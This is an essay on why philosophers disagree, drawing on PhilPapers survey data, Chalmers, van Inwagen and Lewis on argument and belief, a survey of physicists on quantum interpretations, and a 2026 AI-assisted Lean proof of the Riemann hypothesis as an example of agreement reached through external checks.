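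It can also be unclear who the specialists on a question are. In 2009, 46 per cent of philosophers of science held the Humean view of laws, compared with 28 per cent of other philosophers. In 2020, 26 per cent of metaphysicians held it, compared with 40 per cent of other philosophers. Both groups study laws of nature, so anyone who wanted to defer to the experts would first have to choose between them.

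### Samples, questions and time

Both samples come mostly from analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. In 2020, 80 per cent of respondents described themselves as analytic and 6 per cent as continental, and more than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they found no suitable ones that enough respondents would know. Continental philosophers in the sample were less likely than others to favour physicalism or scientific realism, so a survey that gave other traditions more weight would probably have found more disagreement. More than three-quarters of the people invited in 2020 did not complete the survey. Reweighting the answers by gender and speciality changed few results by more than three points, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences between those who completed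 the survey and those who did not.

The choice of questions probably makes philosophers look more divided than they are. Bourget and Chalmers chose widely discussed topics, and philosophers tend to discuss what they disagree about. Frances argues in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress* that philosophers agree on plenty of substantive claims. The answers to some of the practical questions added in 2020 fit this view. About 82 per cent of respondents thought first-trimester abortion was permissible when there are no special circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment was impermissible.

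Van Inwagen and Chalmers both treat it as settled that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, but 24 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward the view that it is. Even among epistemologists who chose one of the listed answers, 20 per cent did. Some of them may have had in mind a demanding kind of justification that the people in Gettier's cases lack. That would make the disagreement partly verbal, but philosophers are still further from unanimity on this question than the usual accounts suggest.

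Broad answers can also make agreement look greater than it is. In the full 2020 sample, 52 per cent favoured physicalism, but when a separate question offered five theories of consciousness, the most popular, functionalism, had only 33 per cent. Functionalism defines mental states by the role they play in producing other states and behaviour. Two people who both choose "physicalism" may also mean different things by it. Bourget and Chalmers used short labels partly because longer descriptions would have introduced ambiguities of their own. The fixed format makes the questions easy to reuse, and researchers have since put them to AI models.

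Eleven years is a short time to look for convergence. Compatibilism gained 3.7 points across comparable departments, and at that rate it would gain about 34 points in a century, a major change. But two surveys are too few to distinguish a slow trend from chance variation. They also don't show how philosophy compares with the sciences over the same years, because there were no matching surveys of chemists or biologists, and surveys of physicists have mostly covered the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

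## Why philosophical arguments rarely compel opponents

Philosophers often disagree even when they all know the main arguments. Ancient sceptics had a general account of how this can happen. Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived around AD 200, recorded five "modes", or patterns of objection, in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The biographer Diogenes Laertius credits them to Agrippa, an obscure sceptic.

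Two of the modes raise a doubt about a claim: people disagree about it, and how a thing appears depends on who is judging it and in what circumstances. The other three block attempts to remove the doubt. If someone defends the claim with a reason, the sceptic asks for a reason to believe that reason, and so on. The defender can keep giving new reasons without end (regress), return to something already in dispute (circularity), or stop and assume the point without a reason (hypothesis). But if she may do that, her opponent may assume the opposite. Sextus recommended suspending judgement.

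The modes alone can't explain why philosophers fail to agree, because they apply just as well to geometry. Euclid's proofs also rest on assumptions, and Sextus attacked the geometers for it. Mathematicians still agree about Euclid's theorems because hardly anyone objects to his starting from those assumptions. Philosophers must start from assumptions too, but their opponents are much more willing to assume the opposite.

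### Premises that opponents can reject

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers describes this difference in terms of what a community will accept. A consensus premise is one that nearly everyone in a field accepts, or could deny only by accepting serious drawbacks. A decisive argument uses only consensus premises and inference steps. He thinks scientists have many decisive arguments for strong conclusions and philosophers have very few, because of premise deniability, which means that an opponent can nearly always reject some premise without serious drawbacks.

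A decisive argument in this sense can still have a false conclusion. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne, 2013) gives the example of the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space and carried light. They had excellent arguments for the ether and agreed that it existed, but it does not.

Philosophers have some consensus premises, including anything mathematicians have proved or scientists have observed, but they usually need a further premise to reach a philosophical conclusion. Presentists, for example, believe that only the present exists. According to the theory of relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening now, and no measurement shows that one of them is right. This refutes presentism only if there is nothing more to time than physics describes. A presentist can accept every measurement but reject that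 premise by holding that a real present exists that no experiment can detect. Chalmers counts this among the few cases in which science has put strong pressure on a philosophical view, yet presentism still has serious defenders.

Rejecting a premise in this way is logical. If an argument is valid, its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. So anyone who is sure the conclusion is false can infer that at least one premise is false. Philosophers say that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Modus ponens is the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", and modus tollens is the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

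G. E. Moore argued backwards against scepticism. He said that he knew there were hands in front of him, and that this refuted any theory of knowledge on which he did not. David Lewis called claims "Moorean facts" if they are more certain than the premises of any argument against them, and gave as one example that people know a lot. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, doubts that anything very interesting is so secure that people can dismiss every argument against it by modus tollens. He would give common sense a great deal of weight, but would allow that an argument could outweigh it. On this view, how far someone can reasonably argue backwards depends on how confident they are of each premise and of the conclusion.

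### How far a valid argument limits belief

Probabilities make this precise. Suppose that C follows from A and B together. C can be false only if A is false or B is false, so the probability that C is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that A is false and that B is false. In symbols, 1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)), which rearranges to

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

Someone who gives A and B a probability of 0.9 each must therefore give C at least 0.8. An opponent who gives C only 0.1 can satisfy the laws of probability just as well if she thinks one of the premises is probably false, for instance by giving A 0.95 and B 0.15.

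The argument can still show an opponent that she has to change her mind about something. Suppose she gave A and B probabilities of 0.9 each and C 0.1 before she noticed the connection. C is now 0.7 below the minimum of 0.8. She can raise C to 0.8, lower B to 0.2, or make several smaller changes, but she cannot leave all three figures alone. Someone who began with no view about C, at 0.5, is 0.3 below the minimum and has no strong belief about C to give up.

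We would therefore expect arguments to work best on people who have not yet taken a side. Chalmers has the impression that this is true of his own work. He and Andy Clark argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can literally be part of someone's mind. He suspects that this argument persuaded more people than his arguments against physicalism did, because fewer people already had a firm view on the question.

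Long arguments constrain belief in their conclusions less than short ones. If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's probability can be as low as 0.5, and with ten such premises it can be zero. Even if the ten premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.35.

Chalmers's best-known argument against physicalism illustrates this. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a human being but has no conscious experience. The argument's two main premises are that zombies are conceivable, meaning that someone can imagine them in detail without contradiction, and that if they are conceivable, they are possible. If they are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone is conscious, and physicalism is false. Few philosophers dispute this last step, because physicalism is usually taken to imply that the physical facts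 guarantee everything else.

The two main premises of the zombie argument against physicalism are that zombies are conceivable and that, if they are conceivable, they are possible. Someone who assigns each premise a probability of 0.9 must assign at least 0.8 to the conclusion that physicalism is false. A physicalist who assigns that conclusion 0.1 can assign 0.95 to the first premise and 0.15 to the second. Another physicalist can swap these two probabilities, so the two agree about the conclusion even though each accepts the premise that the other rejects.

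Both kinds of physicalist seem to exist. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 36 per cent of philosophers said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 23 per cent that they are possible, and 16 per cent that they are inconceivable. So 59 per cent accepted that zombies are conceivable. The survey does not show whether the 16 per cent accepted the step from conceivable to possible. If they all did, 39 per cent accepted that step and 36 per cent rejected it. Each premise could therefore have had more supporters than opponents, even though only 23 per cent of philosophers accepted both.

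Physicalists who reject the step from conceivability to possibility can point to water. People seem able to conceive of water that is not H2O, but if Kripke is right about such identities, such water is impossible. Defenders of the zombie argument reply that people are really imagining some other liquid that looks and behaves like water, which is possible. They say this explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Many physicalists answer that people have peculiar concepts of their own experiences, and that these concepts make zombies seem possible when they are not. Each reply adds a premise that the other side can reject.

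### Why refutations succeed more often

Arguments against specific theories have a better record. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief is a claim about every case, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she does not seem to know the time. The argument depends only on that judgement, which most philosophers find very hard to deny. Even so, the 2020 survey showed that this standard example of a decisive argument has not persuaded everybody.

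David Lewis's 1976 argument about conditionals relies on mathematics instead of a judgement about a case. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. How probable is it that if the number is even, it is a six? The natural answer is one third, which is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. Some philosophers had proposed that the probability of "if A then C" always equals the conditional probability of C given A.

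Lewis first split the probability of the conditional into two parts, depending on whether C is true:

P(if A then C) = P(if A then C, given C) × P(C) + P(if A then C, given not-C) × P(not-C).

If the proposal holds for every rational person, it holds for someone who has just learned that C is true. She is certain of C whether or not A is true, so for her the conditional has probability 1. Likewise, for someone who has just learned that C is false, the conditional has probability 0. Putting these values into the equation gives P(if A then C) = P(C). The original proposal then implies that the probability of C given A always equals the probability of C alone, but in the die example the first is one third and the second is one sixth.

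Lewis's proof did not end the debate either. Some philosophers keep a version of the proposal by denying that conditionals are true or false in the ordinary way. The "probability" of a conditional then measures only how acceptable it is, and Lewis's way of splitting it into parts no longer works.

In an informal internet survey, Chalmers asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as successful. The great majority of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was Russell's proof that a basic law of Frege's logic leads to contradiction. Another was the case of the perfect actor, who behaves exactly as if in pain but feels none, which counts against the view that pain is just a way of behaving. A few had positive conclusions, including Descartes's argument that he must exist because he is thinking. Chalmers regards these conclusions as at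 best marginal answers to big questions, or as short of near-universal agreement.

General theories survive because their defenders can give up the version that an argument refutes. According to simple utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Critics object that a surgeon would then have to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others. Two-level utilitarians reply that in everyday life people should follow the rules that produce the most well-being. A rule that let surgeons kill their patients would have terrible results.

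Something similar happened in the debate about free will. Many philosophers thought that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing, and that determinism therefore rules out responsibility. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides on his own to do something, unaware that a manipulator would have made him do it if he had hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible. Some philosophers who accept that he is responsible still think determinism is incompatible with responsibility, but they now argue that this is because nobody in a deterministic world is the ultimate source of their actions.

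Chalmers says that arguments typically produce "sophisticated disagreement". Philosophers abandon crude versions of a theory, learn what they must accept to keep the rest, and then have the same kind of dispute about the refined versions. He compares the surviving views to a fractal, with gaps at every scale but few large regions missing. Scientists can also protect a theory by changing their background assumptions, but they more often agree on when the result is no longer worth defending.

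Chalmers thinks that many imperfect philosophical arguments rarely compel opponents together when no single one does, because someone who can reject each argument while giving up little can usually reject them all while giving up little. Many small sacrifices could add up to a large one, but they often overlap. For example, a physicalist who denies that whatever is conceivable is possible can use that one denial to answer every argument that relies on the principle.

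### Van Inwagen's test

A good argument can fail to convert its fiercest critics, so van Inwagen proposed a test that ignores their reaction. He presented it in his Gifford Lectures, *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), and developed it in a later book. He imagines a supporter and an opponent of some claim debating before an audience of agnostics who lean neither way. An argument succeeds if the supporter could use it to convert the audience, despite everything the opponent could say against it.

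Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* quotes van Inwagen's conditions for an ideal debate, in which all participants have the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, are honest and patient, and have unlimited time, a quiet room, a blackboard and enough chalk. Van Inwagen (2005) explains in *The Problem of Evil* that the debaters care only whether the agnostics will accept a premise, not whether the other debater will. The opponent only has to keep the agnostics undecided, not prove the claim false.

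Van Inwagen concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis could convince ideal agnostics. *Philosophical success* (Hanna, 2014) reports that his evidence is the disagreement among real philosophers. He thinks that if an argument could convince ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have more support than any substantive thesis now has. Real philosophers are not ideal, but he believes that long discussion among able people is close enough to the ideal debate for its results to count as evidence.

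Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, think van Inwagen's test is too strict. He rejected two even stricter tests, one requiring an argument to convince every rational person and the other an ideal opponent, because no philosophical argument could pass them. Fischer and Tognazzini ask why the same objection doesn't apply to his own test, since no substantive argument passes it either. He could fairly reply that a good test need not guarantee that anything passes, but then he would need another reason to reject the stricter tests.

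Hanna finds two gaps in the test. First, van Inwagen does not say how strong the evidence has to be before the agnostics change their minds. He often compares them to a jury in a criminal trial, which must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna thinks that a lower standard may be enough for knowledge, for instance that the conclusion is more likely true than not. The choice of standard can determine whether an argument passes the test. If the agnostics give each of an argument's two premises a probability of 0.9, they must give its conclusion at least 0.8. That meets the lower standard, but a jury that was only 80 per cent sure should acquit.

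The other gap is that van Inwagen expects all the agnostics to react the same way. Hanna points out that intelligent, unbiased people can have different intuitions about a premise. He suggests that an argument succeeds if it would convince enough of the audience, but doesn't say how many is enough. On a generous version of this test, a thesis that 70 per cent of philosophers accept may well have a successful argument for it.

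Hanna also objects that van Inwagen's conclusion undermines itself. The claim that all arguments for substantive philosophical theses fail seems to be a substantive philosophical thesis. If it is, and it is true, then every philosophical argument for it fails too. The claim could still be true, but van Inwagen could not say that his argument would persuade ideal agnostics to accept it. The philosopher David Alexander draws other awkward consequences from the test. If no argument can convert ideal agnostics, people who begin as agnostics should stay agnostic for ever, and even an ideal supporter of a thesis must believe it for some reason other than a philosophical argument.

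Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly think the idea of an ideal agnostic does not make sense in the cases that matter most. They imagine the best possible argument, a plainly valid one from premises everyone knows to an important philosophical conclusion. Perfect reasoners would already have drawn the conclusion from those premises. They could not be agnostic about it, so there would be no one to convert, and the argument would fail the test.

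Hu replies that people can know two things without putting them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people send flowers to graves, without ever having thought that people send the reproductive organs of plants to graves. An argument could therefore still teach the agnostics something. McGrath and Kelly can answer that agnostics with unlimited time would work through every combination of what they know. Hu suggests giving them unlimited time only once the debate begins, which keeps the test coherent but makes the agnostics less ideal. Even if McGrath and Kelly are right, they have shown only that van Inwagen's definition of success is flawed, not that philosophers have an argument this good.

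John Keller holds that an argument's success can vary from person to person. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, he recommends a version of this view on which an argument succeeds for a person if they know it is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true. Many philosophical arguments might then succeed for some people and fail for others. Hu, who is not discussing Keller, explains why many people dislike this kind of relativism: it seems odd to say that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem succeeds for mathematicians and fails for politicians who cannot follow it. Keller's view allows individuals to learn a great deal from philosophical arguments, but it does not help a divided community work out which of its members have done so.

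It is also very hard to find out what ideal agnostics would think. Van Inwagen, who believes in God, applied his test to the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not allow the suffering we see. He thinks the agnostics would remain undecided, because for all they know God had to allow evil to give people free will. Louise Antony, who defends the atheist's side, answers that this story only replaces one mystery with another, and she thinks the argument succeeds. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also a theist, doubts that anyone but God could know what an ideal audience would conclude. People seem to expect the agnostics to side with them, so those who disagree about an argument also disagree about whether it passes the test.

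### What a failure to persuade shows

Chalmers accepts that few arguments for positive philosophical theses have convinced nearly everyone, but he denies that this makes them bad arguments. People reason too imperfectly for their reactions to show what ideal reasoners would think. An argument can also give someone knowledge of its conclusion even though her colleagues reject it, because they may wrongly deny a premise she knows is true.

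Ballantyne separates what people do accept from what they ought to accept. He calls an argument knockdown if rejecting it would be strongly irrational for anyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt that she does. Philosophers could have such an argument and still disagree about it, because they may not be reliable judges of philosophical claims and because philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand. He therefore thinks widespread disagreement does not settle whether philosophy has any knockdown arguments.

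Ballantyne adds that scientists and historians may have supplied philosophers with some knockdown arguments. Geologists have established that the continents move, so something exists and motion is real, which some philosophers have denied. The pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. A sceptic will reply that the historical evidence would look the same if the world had begun five minutes ago with all its records in place. If Ballantyne is right that it would be irrational to take this reply seriously, philosophers have a few knockdown arguments, though probably only for conclusions that nearly everyone already accepted.

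Disagreement is better evidence that philosophical arguments fail a less demanding test that Chalmers considers, which is whether they would persuade every competent agnostic. Competence here is a high standard, but many real philosophers meet it. The most able philosophers, by any reasonably neutral measure, seem to disagree about the big questions as much as everyone else. If competence were enough to see which arguments are good, we would expect them to agree more. So most arguments for positive theses probably fail this test, even if ideal reasoners would accept some of them.

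### Prices and starting points

David Lewis thought philosophers should expect less from argument. "Philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively," he wrote in a passage that Ballantyne quotes, adding that Gödel and Gettier may be exceptions. For Lewis, the purpose of an argument is to show what else someone has to believe in order to keep a position. Philosophers can agree about what each position requires them to believe and still disagree about which positions are worth keeping.

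Lewis himself accepted a theory that conflicts unusually badly with common sense. He believed that every way a world could be is a way that some real world is, so there are real worlds, as solid as ours, that contain talking donkeys. He admitted that the conflict was serious, but thought the theory explained so much about possibility, properties and other matters that it was worth believing. Most philosophers who knew these benefits still thought they didn't justify so great a conflict with common sense.

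Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh a gain in explanation against a loss in plausibility, and how large the loss seems depends on what each of them already believed. As Nolan explains, Lewis held that nobody can build a whole system of beliefs from scratch, so a credible theory must not depart too far from what people already thought. This is sensible advice for each person, but people who start with different opinions can all follow it and still reach different theories.

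It is an open question whether both sides of a philosophical dispute can be fully rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude to any claim. If so, at least one side in most disputes has misjudged the evidence, unless the two sides have different evidence. Permissivists think that the same evidence can allow more than one rational attitude. Ballantyne describes Roger White's objection that if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, choosing between them seems as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Permissivists can reply that nobody chooses in this way, because people interpret new evidence in light of the opinions they already have.

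In *Quam dilecta*, van Inwagen asks how he can be justified in believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when equally able philosophers know the same arguments and disagree. According to Hanna, he has suggested that some people have an insight into a question that others lack. If such an insight counts as evidence, the two sides have different evidence, and the uniqueness thesis allows both to be rational. But a mistaken person can also feel that she has an insight, and her opponents cannot inspect it.

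Lewis's preferred theory of rational belief was Bayesian. On this theory, people start with degrees of belief, or credences, and revise them by the rules of probability as they learn more. Nolan notes that the standard version leaves a fair amount of freedom in the starting credences. Suppose one person gives a theory a credence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, and both learn something that is four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If both revise their credences correctly, the first person's rises to about 0.97 and the second's to about 0.31, so they still disagree.

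With enough evidence, the starting points would hardly matter. After five independent results of the same strength, both people would be more than 99 per cent confident. Permissivism about starting credences can therefore explain lasting disagreement in philosophy without predicting the same in physics, provided philosophers get fewer such results. People also converge more easily if they agree on how strongly each result supports the theory, and philosophers often disagree about that. A dualist may think that being able to imagine a zombie is strong evidence against physicalism, while a physicalist thinks people would find zombies just as easy to imagine if physicalism were true.

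## Distance from data and the lack of external checks

Compared with philosophers, physicists get more results that both sides of a dispute have to accept. A common explanation is that theories in physics lie closer to observation. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Reports of what someone has just seen lie at the edge, the theories of physics further in, and logic and the most general claims about reality near the middle. When an observation conflicts with the whole, people have to change some belief, but they can choose which. Quine concluded that they can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of the others.

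Astronomers have used this freedom. By the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody could find the planet he proposed. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Both adjustments protected Newton's theory, and astronomers could test both with a telescope. A presentist can also protect a theory by positing a real present, but no experiment can detect that present.

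Scientists also agree more often than philosophers on when to give up such an adjustment. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests that an inference good enough for science gives weaker support to a philosophical conclusion. He finds this more plausible than the explanation that philosophers have laxer standards.

### Why distance alone is not enough

Chalmers doubts that distance from data explains much. Scientists also converge on many claims about the distant past and the very small. In the 1950s, for example, cosmologists disagreed about whether the universe began in a hot, dense state or had always looked much as it does now. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint microwave radiation coming from every direction, as expected if heat were left over from a hot beginning. The rival theory had no natural explanation for the radiation, and most cosmologists soon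 gave that theory up and agreed about events more than 13 billion years in the past.

Mathematics seems at least as remote from observation as philosophy, yet mathematicians converge more. If their axioms and intuitions count as data, Chalmers says, we still need to know why philosophers have no similar data, so "distance" mostly renames the problem. He also notes, crediting Larry Solum, that social scientists converge much less than physicists although they work closer to data than philosophers do. Chalmers suspects that this has a separate cause, the complexity of social systems, but it still clearly shows that being close to data is not enough to produce agreement.

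A more promising version of the explanation replaces distance with external checks, meaning tests whose results do not depend on already accepting a claim or its rival. The microwave radiation was evidence about the remote past, but supporters of both theories could read the same instruments. A good check is also repeatable, so that one person's error does not decide the matter, and public, so that critics need not trust anyone's private impressions. Finally, it is hard to ignore, because someone who rejects the result would also have to reject methods or findings that she relies on elsewhere.

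A mathematical proof has all these features. Anyone with the training can recheck the steps, and a critic who rejects a step must also reject a rule she uses in her own work. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, adds that a reader can in principle check a proof without trusting anyone else.

A proof shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians can often avoid arguing about which axioms are true. When some of them dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, they didn't have to refute him, because they were studying a different kind of space. Everyone could accept the theorems about both kinds. Philosophers can rarely resolve a dispute by treating the two sides as describing different things. Two people who disagree about what moral responsibility requires usually both mean the responsibility that makes it fair to punish someone,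 so they cannot both be right. This partly explains why philosophers have nothing like axioms. Mathematicians also disagree when they ask which axioms are true, as some do about the continuum hypothesis.

Physics experiments are less conclusive than proofs, because an instrument may be faulty and its readings need interpretation. But other laboratories can repeat an experiment with different equipment, and physicists on both sides of a dispute usually accept the theory behind the instruments. Later theories also have to fit settled results, as a new theory of gravity has to get the planets' orbits right. Van Inwagen, in a passage that Daly quotes, says that metaphysics has no established facts to learn except facts about what certain people have said. If he is right, a new metaphysical theory has very few settled results to fit.

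Experiments can check only part of what a theory of consciousness claims. Suppose a theory links consciousness to activity that spreads widely through the brain. Experimenters can flash a picture so briefly that people only sometimes report seeing it, then compare brain activity when they report it with brain activity when they don't. Other laboratories can repeat this, and the theory's critics can accept the result. But the experiment detects experiences through reports, so it cannot rule out experiences too faint to report. A physicalist and a dualist can also agree that experience always accompanies widespread activity and still disagree about whether experience is anything more than that activity.

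Philosophers usually test a theory of right action against people's judgements about cases, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. This test is easy to repeat, and most people judge that the killing would be wrong. But some utilitarians say that people feel this way because they grew up with rules that are useful in ordinary life, so the feeling does not count against utilitarianism. Whether the test is good therefore depends on the theory being tested. Observing the consequences could show that five patients survived, but not whether the surgeon acted rightly.

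The "lack of external checks" explanation makes predictions that could turn out false, which suggests it is more than another name for the problem. If it is right, philosophers should agree more where they can check each other's work, and they do. They agree most about which claims are inconsistent and what follows from what. Scientists should also disagree where they have no check.

### Physicists on quantum mechanics

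Quantum mechanics allows a test of the second prediction, because the same physicists face some questions that experiments can check very well and others that experiments can hardly check at all. They use the same equations and agree about what experiments will show, but they have several interpretations of the reality behind the equations, and these broadly predict the same results.

In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and invited people attending a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland to respond as well. More than 1,100 people responded, most of them physicists, according to *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s report. The table gives the share of respondents who favoured each of the main interpretations. The wavefunction is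 the mathematical description of an object's quantum state, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each result.

| Interpretation | Main idea | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties such as location are not fixed until someone measures them | 36 |
| Epistemic | The wavefunction describes information, not physical reality | 17 |
| Many worlds | Every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality | 15 |
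| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7 |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction sometimes collapses to a definite state by itself | 4 |
| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4 |

If we leave out everyone who gave another answer, two randomly chosen respondents would agree with probability 0.27, compared with 0.17 if they were evenly split among the six views. Corrected for chance in the same way as the figures for philosophers, this comes to about 0.13. Physicists are therefore about as divided on this question as philosophers were in 2009 on whether the mind is physical, where the figure was 0.12.

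They were also divided on narrower points. Thirty-six per cent said that the wavefunction represents something real, 47 per cent that it is only a useful tool and 8 per cent that it describes subjective beliefs about results. Forty-five per cent said that there is a boundary between the quantum world and the classical world of everyday objects, and 45 per cent said that there is not.

Physicists may disagree partly because many of them have not thought much about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Only 24 per cent believed that their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. The physicist Renato Renner suspects that many of his colleagues use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means. Only 20 per cent of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the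 lowest share of any group. But reflection does not remove the difficulty. People who work on foundations told *Nature* that every interpretation requires some sacrifice, much as David Lewis said of philosophical theories.

The survey has other limits. At most about 7 per cent of the researchers whom *Nature* emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The question of interpretation is also arguably philosophical, so the survey cannot separate the effect of lacking an external check from whatever else makes philosophical questions hard. The survey does count against blaming the whole problem on philosophers' training or profession, because people with a physicist's training and career are just as divided.

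A question that lacks an external check may also gain one later. Einstein and Niels Bohr argued for years about whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and no experiment seemed able to help. In the 1960s John Bell found a way to test the question. He considered pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even at a great distance. He assumed that the particles have their properties before they are measured and that nothing done to one can instantly affect the other. In a standard version of the test, physicists combine four correlations into a number that cannot exceed 2 if both assumptions hold. Quantum mechanics allows values up to about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2.

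The experiments showed that the two assumptions can't both be true, but physicists still disagree about which to give up. Supporters of Bohmian mechanics, for example, hold that particles have definite positions and accept influence at a distance. In the survey, 39 per cent said that action at a distance is real, although some of them may have meant only that an observer's information changes instantly. Fifty-eight per cent expected experiments to help decide between the viable interpretations.

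### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Recent mathematics shows how quickly people can agree when they do have a check. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and David Hilbert listed among his problems in 1900, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has a standard extension to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a smooth estimate.

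On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A formal proof like this has to pass an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

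The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), sets out four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof from it.
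- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several proof checkers guards against a mistake in any one of them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that earlier that year AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers, including Lean's central one. He therefore wrote another checker, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code.

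Mathematicians thus agreed that the hypothesis is true before anyone had understood the whole argument. At about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another draft proof, 940 pages long and written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that people using AI models pointed out problems with it within hours. A good check can lead people to agree that a theorem is true without a shared understanding of why, and it can expose a faulty argument just as quickly.

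According to De Toffoli and Duede, AI systems had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May of that year, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and answered hundreds of other open questions in October. Nothing similar has happened in philosophy, but this contrast is weaker evidence than the agreement about Alpöge's proof. AI companies have put great effort into mathematics, partly because automatic checks also provide verifiable rewards for training, and nobody has made a comparable effort in philosophy.

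Philosophers could write their arguments in Lean too, but they would seldom gain much. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains why someone must first check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this at once. A formal definition of "free action" would be much harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about what it has to capture. Lean could confirm that an argument about free will is valid, but critics of such an argument usually accept its validity and reject a premise.

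The proof has also started a dispute that Lean cannot settle. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the recent AI proofs do not meet this standard. Their opponents can say that a proof only has to establish its conclusion. Chalmers's test for verbal disputes would have both sides stop using the word "proof". They could then agree that the code establishes the theorem and that nobody yet understands why it is true. They might still disagree about whether establishing a theorem matters more than understanding it, a question no program can check.

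### From scientific results to philosophical conclusions

Scientists have external checks, but philosophers usually can't settle their own questions with scientific results alone. They need a bridging premise to connect a scientific finding to a philosophical conclusion, and Chalmers observes that these premises are often about as controversial as the conclusions they support.

The probability rule for valid arguments shows how much this matters. Suppose a philosopher gives a scientific finding a probability of 0.9, and gives 0.6 to the bridging premise that if the finding is correct, some philosophical view is false. She must then give a probability of at least 0.5 to the claim that the view is false. If better experiments raise the probability of the finding to 0.99, that minimum rises only to 0.59. More data on the finding can never push the minimum above 0.6, the probability of the bridging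 premise, even if she becomes certain of the finding.

For relativity and presentism, the bridging premise is that there is no more to time than physics describes. Evolution bears on belief in God in a similar way. Before Darwin, the intricate structure of living things was one of the main reasons for believing in a designer, and natural selection explains that structure without one. This weakens an argument for God's existence, but concluding that there is no God requires a further premise, such as that nobody should believe in a God they do not need to explain nature. Many theists reject that premise and hold that God made a world in which life would evolve. Chalmers counts evolution, like relativity, as only a partial exception to the general rule, because modified versions of theism still have serious defenders.

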